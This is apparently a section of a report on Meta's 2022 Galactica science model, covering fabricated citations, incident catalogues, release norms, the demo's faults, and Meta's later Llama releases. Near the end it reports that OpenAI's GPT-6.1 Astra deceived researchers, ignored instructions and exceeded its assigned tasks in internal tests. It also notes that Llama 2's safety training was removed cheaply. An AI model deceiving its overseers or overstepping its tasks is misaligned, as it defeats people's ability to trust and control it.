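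Black was therefore right that such material would get into submissions, and much of it has also got past peer review. A non-existent paper is among the easiest errors to check, so reviewers have probably missed subtler ones too. Hosseini, whom Retraction Watch interviewed about the audit, called the fabricated references the "tip of the iceberg". infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026) reprints his statement that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are a bigger problem and that nobody can yet detect them reliably. There is still little evidence that false text changes what people think. The Decoder reports a warning that fabricated references are entering papers that shape clinical guidelines. They could plausibly affect patients this way, but the warning doesn't show that any treatment has changed.

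These counts do not show that Galactica caused the problem. They do not include which program produced each reference, and Topaz's team found the sharpest increase in mid-2024, about a year and a half after the demo closed, as AI writing tools were spreading. The figures support Black's reasoning about this kind of text, and that reasoning applies to any fluent model.

False content is also a separate problem from volume, though Elton and Marcus objected to both. A thousand sound but trivial papers would waste reviewers' time without misleading anyone. The preprint server arXiv has different rules for the two problems. To limit low-quality submissions, it requires first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. In 2026 it also announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence"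 of unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) lists as examples citations to non-existent papers and a leftover AI-generated instruction to fill in the real numbers.

Specialists in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Even perfect enforcement would miss the errors that worried Black most, because a confident, muddled explanation with real references contains no incontrovertible evidence that a model wrote it.

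Mathematics now has a much better check. In 2026, AI systems have written proofs in the Lean language, and the Lean program accepts a proof only if every step follows, no matter how authoritative it sounds. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that this sort of verification was still missing. People must still confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. No comparable program can check a claim about crushed glass or the date of a physicist's doctorate.

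### Whether Galactica itself did harm

Two public catalogues list the episode as an AI incident. One of them, the AI Incident Database, records it as incident 399, *Meta AI's Scientific Paper Generator Reportedly Produced Inaccurate and Harmful Content*. The entry describes a generator that "sometimes produced bad science" and blocked queries on certain topics and groups. It lists minority groups, Meta and Facebook as the alleged victims, although Meta and Facebook are also listed as the developers. An automatic classifier filed the incident under false or misleading information and marked it as unintentional.

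The entry is based on three sources: the MIT Technology Review article, a Twitter thread of personal opinion, and Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). Both articles describe Galactica's output, the criticism and the withdrawal, but neither identifies anyone who acted on one of Galactica's false articles or a paper that included one.

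The other catalogue is a monitor run by the OECD. Its entry, *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content*, classes the episode as an incident, meaning that harm occurred, rather than a hazard, meaning that it might have. The stated reason is that the outputs "directly led to harms" such as the spread of inaccurate science. The only examples given are the outputs themselves and the damage to Meta's reputation. According to a label on the entry, an AI system wrote this reasoning, and the OECD warns readers not to take it as an official view. The racist text that visitors saw may well count as harm, but neither catalogue documents a case in which Galactica's false science reached a journal or a patient.

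## Release norms: what Galactica's launch lacked and what Meta changed afterwards

A release norm is a shared expectation about what a developer should do before releasing a model, such as testing it or documenting its faults. When Meta launched Galactica, no one had the authority to settle these expectations. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) pointed out that the field had no standards body. She also cited a survey in which researchers who work on language split about evenly on whether developers are responsible when others misuse a system they released.

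When Meta released Galactica, it hosted a demo, published the weights and told the public what the model was for. A developer can do any of these without the others, though arguments about the release often treat them as one decision. Some are also easier to reverse than others. A developer can close a demo in minutes but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Where Galactica stood among the levels of access

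Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, sorts releases into six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own page or app | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | A connection for the user's own programs | GPT-3 at its launch |
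| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and all other components | BLOOM |

For hosted, API and downloadable releases, the developer also chooses between public access and gated access, which is limited to people whose applications it approves.

Meta gave the public a hosted version of Galactica and a downloadable one at the same time, which was unusual for a model of its size. Solaiman's timeline shows that large companies had mostly kept their more powerful language models closed since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the risks between stages. The idea that developers should release models cautiously therefore predated Galactica. Galactica came in five sizes, so Meta could have staged its release in much the same way.

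After critics objected, Meta closed the demo but left the weights up. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit it, update the safeguards or end the service. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. On that view, Meta withdrew the less dangerous half of the release, though anyone with a browser could use the demo, while running the largest Galactica model took a server that few people had. The weights mattered more for someone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk, but much of the critics' argument was about the tired author who pastes in a generated paragraph and believes it, and for that author the demo mattered more.

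### Faults that reviewers found in the launch

One of the three sources in the AI Incident Database's entry on Galactica is a Twitter thread by Omar Sanseviero of Hugging Face (osanseviero, 2022). The thread is more balanced than its inclusion there suggests. Sanseviero praised Meta for publishing the model when other companies were closing theirs, and for the demo, which let a wider range of people look for failures. He also found the model technically impressive.

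His first complaint was that the announcement hyped the model. He wrote that it mixed research with a finished product, and that talk of "solving" information overload would lead people to misuse the model. He found the documentation thin for such a powerful model, with unclear limits and a model card (a summary of a model's uses and faults) that was hard to find. The demo's pages looked too much like real papers, and nothing in them would identify the text as generated once it had left the site. Visitors who found an error had no way to flag it there and could only post it on Twitter.

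The lack of a button for reporting errors probably hurt the team as well as the public. The team wanted to learn how people would use the model, and a button would have let visitors send them its failures directly. Without one, visitors who wanted to report a bad answer had to do so publicly. Marking the generated text would have been harder than adding a button. Solaiman found no successful case of watermarking, which hides an identifying signal in a model's output, at scale in a large generative system. Sanseviero also suggested a licence restricting how people may use the model, but Solaiman notes that such licences are difficult to enforce once people can download the weights.

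The demo had one safeguard, a content filter, which made matters worse. According to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*, it blocked entire categories of research. Sanseviero named queer theory and AIDS among the blocked content and objected that the filter further marginalised minorities. The filter also contradicted the model's purpose, since a system meant to store scientific knowledge should cover AIDS. OpenAI had drawn similar complaints about its image generator DALL-E 2.

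Taylor told Lambert that the team had added a block list of the kind now common in demos, and that its false positives offended people too. A list of forbidden words is a crude filter because it can't separate a study of an epidemic from an insult to the people who caught the disease, and it lets through a politely worded article that recommends eating glass. This is consistent with Greene's experience of getting an encyclopedia entry praising antisemitism from a demo that would not produce text about queer theory.

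In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng supported the researchers and asked people to treat them with respect, but he would have preferred Meta to assess the demo more thoroughly before launch. He acknowledged that no robust framework existed for weighing such a model's benefits against its harms. He suggested a limited-access trial, in which outsiders would test whether the model was useful while the developer looked for ways to reduce harm and wrote down its reasoning.

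A trial like this would have suited the team's purpose fairly well. The team wanted to collect scientific questions, and scientists who had applied for access would mostly have asked those. The open page also attracted journalists and pranksters. A trial would have been slower, though, and the team wanted to be first.

### Four disclaimers against one promise

In the statement Willison (2023) reposted, Taylor said the demo had four disclaimers about hallucination. Sanseviero had seen the demo and still asked for clearer disclaimers.

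The demo's warnings were probably too general rather than too few. A general warning that a model may hallucinate does not help a reader decide which sentences to doubt. The team could have told visitors when to check. It had already warned in the model card that hallucination was worse for less cited concepts, but few visitors to the demo would have looked there.

Meta's people also promoted Galactica in ways that conflicted with the warnings. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* quotes LeCun's launch-day promise of a complete paper with references. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* includes an MIT Technology Review passage that describes the model as promoted to researchers and students as a shortcut. A shortcut is useful only if people can skip some of the work, but anyone who followed the disclaimers would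 still have had to do that work, including checking every reference in the promised paper.

Pineau, who described the release as low-key, told VentureBeat that Meta never intended people to use Galactica "to actually write your papers", but LeCun had described exactly that use. She conceded that Meta had "probably misjudged" expectations and said that she would "manage the release" if it happened today.

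### Whether the backlash was overblown

Taylor's 2023 statement is the fullest admission of fault by anyone involved. The team was about a tenth the size of others working on language models. He wrote that its members were overstretched and "lost situational awareness" when they put a base model online "without checks". They had foreseen the likely criticisms but lost sight of them under the workload, and had assumed that people would accept a base model "warts and all" in a spirit of openness. Since the demo had a filter, "without checks" presumably means that nobody had properly tested the demo in the form the public would see.

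He sounded less contrite in the later interview with Lambert. He said the team had known that the demo was a risk and that people might not be ready for such a model, especially from Meta. He said they probably took much more risk than they should have, but that if history could be rerun several times, the launch would sometimes have succeeded. He called the criticism "obviously overblown".

Lambert agrees, on the grounds that Galactica appeared before the field had clear norms for language model demos. He is partly right. The argument over GPT-2 was about releasing the model itself, and a page where anyone could type requests to a model of this size was newer. But some of what the critics asked for was already ordinary practice. Solaiman lists model cards for GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and Meta had published a datasheet describing the training data of OPT-175B. Galactica had a model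 card too, so Sanseviero was asking Meta to improve on something it already did.

The more alarming claims about Galactica in particular during the backlash look exaggerated, because nobody has documented a case in which its text damaged science. But Taylor himself accepts the charge that the team launched it carelessly.

### Why ChatGPT had a different reception

OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days after Meta closed the Galactica demo. Like Galactica, ChatGPT stated falsehoods fluently and confidently, and it invented references. Yet it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat.

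People from Meta tend to attribute this to the company's name. Taylor told Lambert that the 2016 US election was still on people's minds, and that the language model revolution was never going to start at a big technology company. Nolan's *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'* reports that LeCun made a similar point to Forbes, saying that people are impressed by such a tool "if it doesn't come from a big tech company". They have an obvious interest in blaming the audience, but Ng, who had no stake in the launch, also thought that distrust of Meta explained part of the reaction. He compared Galactica with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the little-known Stability AI had released with few safeguards and little criticism. He considered the double standard reasonable because a company's record matters and a large company can push a product to far more people.

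BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in the summer of 2022, is a closer comparison to Galactica than Stable Diffusion is, because hardly anyone consults an image generator for facts. BlenderBot received a barrage of bad press for replies that were sometimes incoherent, offensive or conspiratorial (Fortune, 2023). Public distrust of Meta could explain its failure, but the bot's poor quality could explain it equally well.

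Taylor also attributes much of ChatGPT's success to its chat interface. BlenderBot's chat interface did not help it, but ChatGPT's must have made some difference. In a chat, a person can question a doubtful answer and get a correction, or at least another answer to compare. The Galactica demo returned an article instead, and was awkward to use for anything else. Lambert recalls that a request for a poem about a sad goldfish failed unless the user wrote it as a heading.

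That awkwardness came from the lack of tuning. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Taylor doubts that RLHF would have saved Galactica, given who had made it, and says a better model would not have helped at all. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement, in which he counted releasing an unchecked base model among the mistakes. Tuning would probably have removed some of the worst examples, such as the articles on crushed glass, since developers use it to teach models to refuse such requests. It would have done less for Davis, who asked reasonable questions and got invented dates.

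OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that ChatGPT could write plausible but incorrect answers and said that fixing this was "challenging". Meta had also stated its model's limits, four times on the demo page, so candour alone cannot explain the difference. But OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT as a new way to access the scientific literature. Taylor nearly made this point when he told Lambert that people compare language models with search, where they care more about facts than creativity. His team had invited that comparison by proposing Galactica as a replacement for search engines.

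The two launches differed in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Distrust of Meta may well explain why the reaction was so heated, but it does not explain the complaints themselves. Black and Davis complained about false articles in their own fields, and those complaints would have been just as true of a start-up's model advertised as able to write scientific papers.

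### What Meta changed

Meta was already cautious before Galactica. Taylor told Lambert that Papers with Code had once wanted to host other people's models, but leadership had objected because of the legal risk. After the demo closed, Fortune wrote in January 2023 that it was "no coincidence" that Meta had been so quiet about adding generative AI to its apps, given how the public had received BlenderBot and Galactica, though this was a journalist's inference. LeCun gave a more general explanation the same month, saying that established companies have "less to gain and more to lose" from flawed public demos than start-ups do (quoted in Fast Company's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*).

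The clearest evidence that Galactica affected Meta's later releases comes from 24 February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, a general language model, to researchers who filled out a form. Someone asked LeCun why the form was necessary. According to VentureBeat, he answered that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, meaning Galactica, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society. LeCun, a senior person at Meta, was giving the criticism of Galactica, rather than any harm the model had done, as the reason for a specific decision. But his answer was a retort on social media, and it does not show that Meta would have skipped the form otherwise.

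Meta's restriction on access to LLaMA's weights held for about a week, until someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. That single leak undid most of the restriction. Solaiman explains that gating is unreliable for models people can download because the developer cannot see whether an approved user passes the files on. Stable Diffusion's weights had also leaked in 2022, 12 days after a hosted release. Solaiman still thinks gating is worthwhile because it puts some barriers in the way.

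Pineau drew a different lesson, telling VentureBeat that Galactica had come without a responsible use guide, "which we've learned to do", and that Meta had applied the lessons to its next generation of models. Llama 2, released in July 2023, fits her description. According to a review on the Interconnects blog, *Llama 2*, the release materials included use guidelines and a model card, and safety evaluations took up almost half of the accompanying paper. Meta released a version tuned for chat alongside the base model. It had also given extra weight to the most factual sources in training, partly to "dampen hallucinations". Pineau did not link each of these changes to Galactica, and by then ChatGPT had given every developer a reason to tune its models.

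Meta loosened access with Llama 2. People still had to fill out a form, but the licence now allowed commercial use by any company whose products had fewer than 700 million monthly users. Fast Company called this an about-face. The restriction that LeCun had blamed on Galactica thus lasted less than five months in its original form, while the guidance and testing grew. LeCun told Forbes that Zuckerberg had made the decision after a "big internal debate". In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, a Financial Times interview from the end of 2025, Heikkilä traces the whole Llama effort to the scramble that ChatGPT caused at Meta and reports that LeCun insisted on an open release. Competition with OpenAI explains why Llama exists better than Galactica does. Galactica's documented influence is on the terms of the first Llama release and, by Pineau's account, on the guidance that came with later ones.

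Even that guidance had limited effect. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200 in computing costs. Meta's precautions could protect people who used the model as supplied, including the honest but careless users Galactica's critics had worried about, but could not stop someone determined to remove them.

### Galactica as a lesson for others

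*Agentic publications* (2025), a proposal for scientific papers that readers could question through a language model, cites Galactica as an example of the danger of confident errors. Its safeguards include software that checks whether each reference exists, a default answer that the evidence is inconclusive, and a way for users to flag mistakes, which Sanseviero had found missing from the Galactica demo. Solaiman draws a more favourable lesson, citing Galactica to argue for demos that people without technical training can use, because large numbers of visitors found its flaws so quickly. Lambert suspects that the launch also did Meta some good by giving the company an early, sobering lesson about language models.

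Developers can also look for flaws before the public does. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

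There is no evidence that Galactica influenced this decision, and Astra's faults concerned what a model does when it acts on someone's behalf, while Galactica only wrote text. Still, OpenAI did the testing that Taylor says his team skipped. Because it found the faults in private, outsiders cannot examine them, and people who want to know what Astra did have to rely on OpenAI and the press. In November 2022, anyone who doubted Black or Greene could open the Galactica demo and try a prompt.
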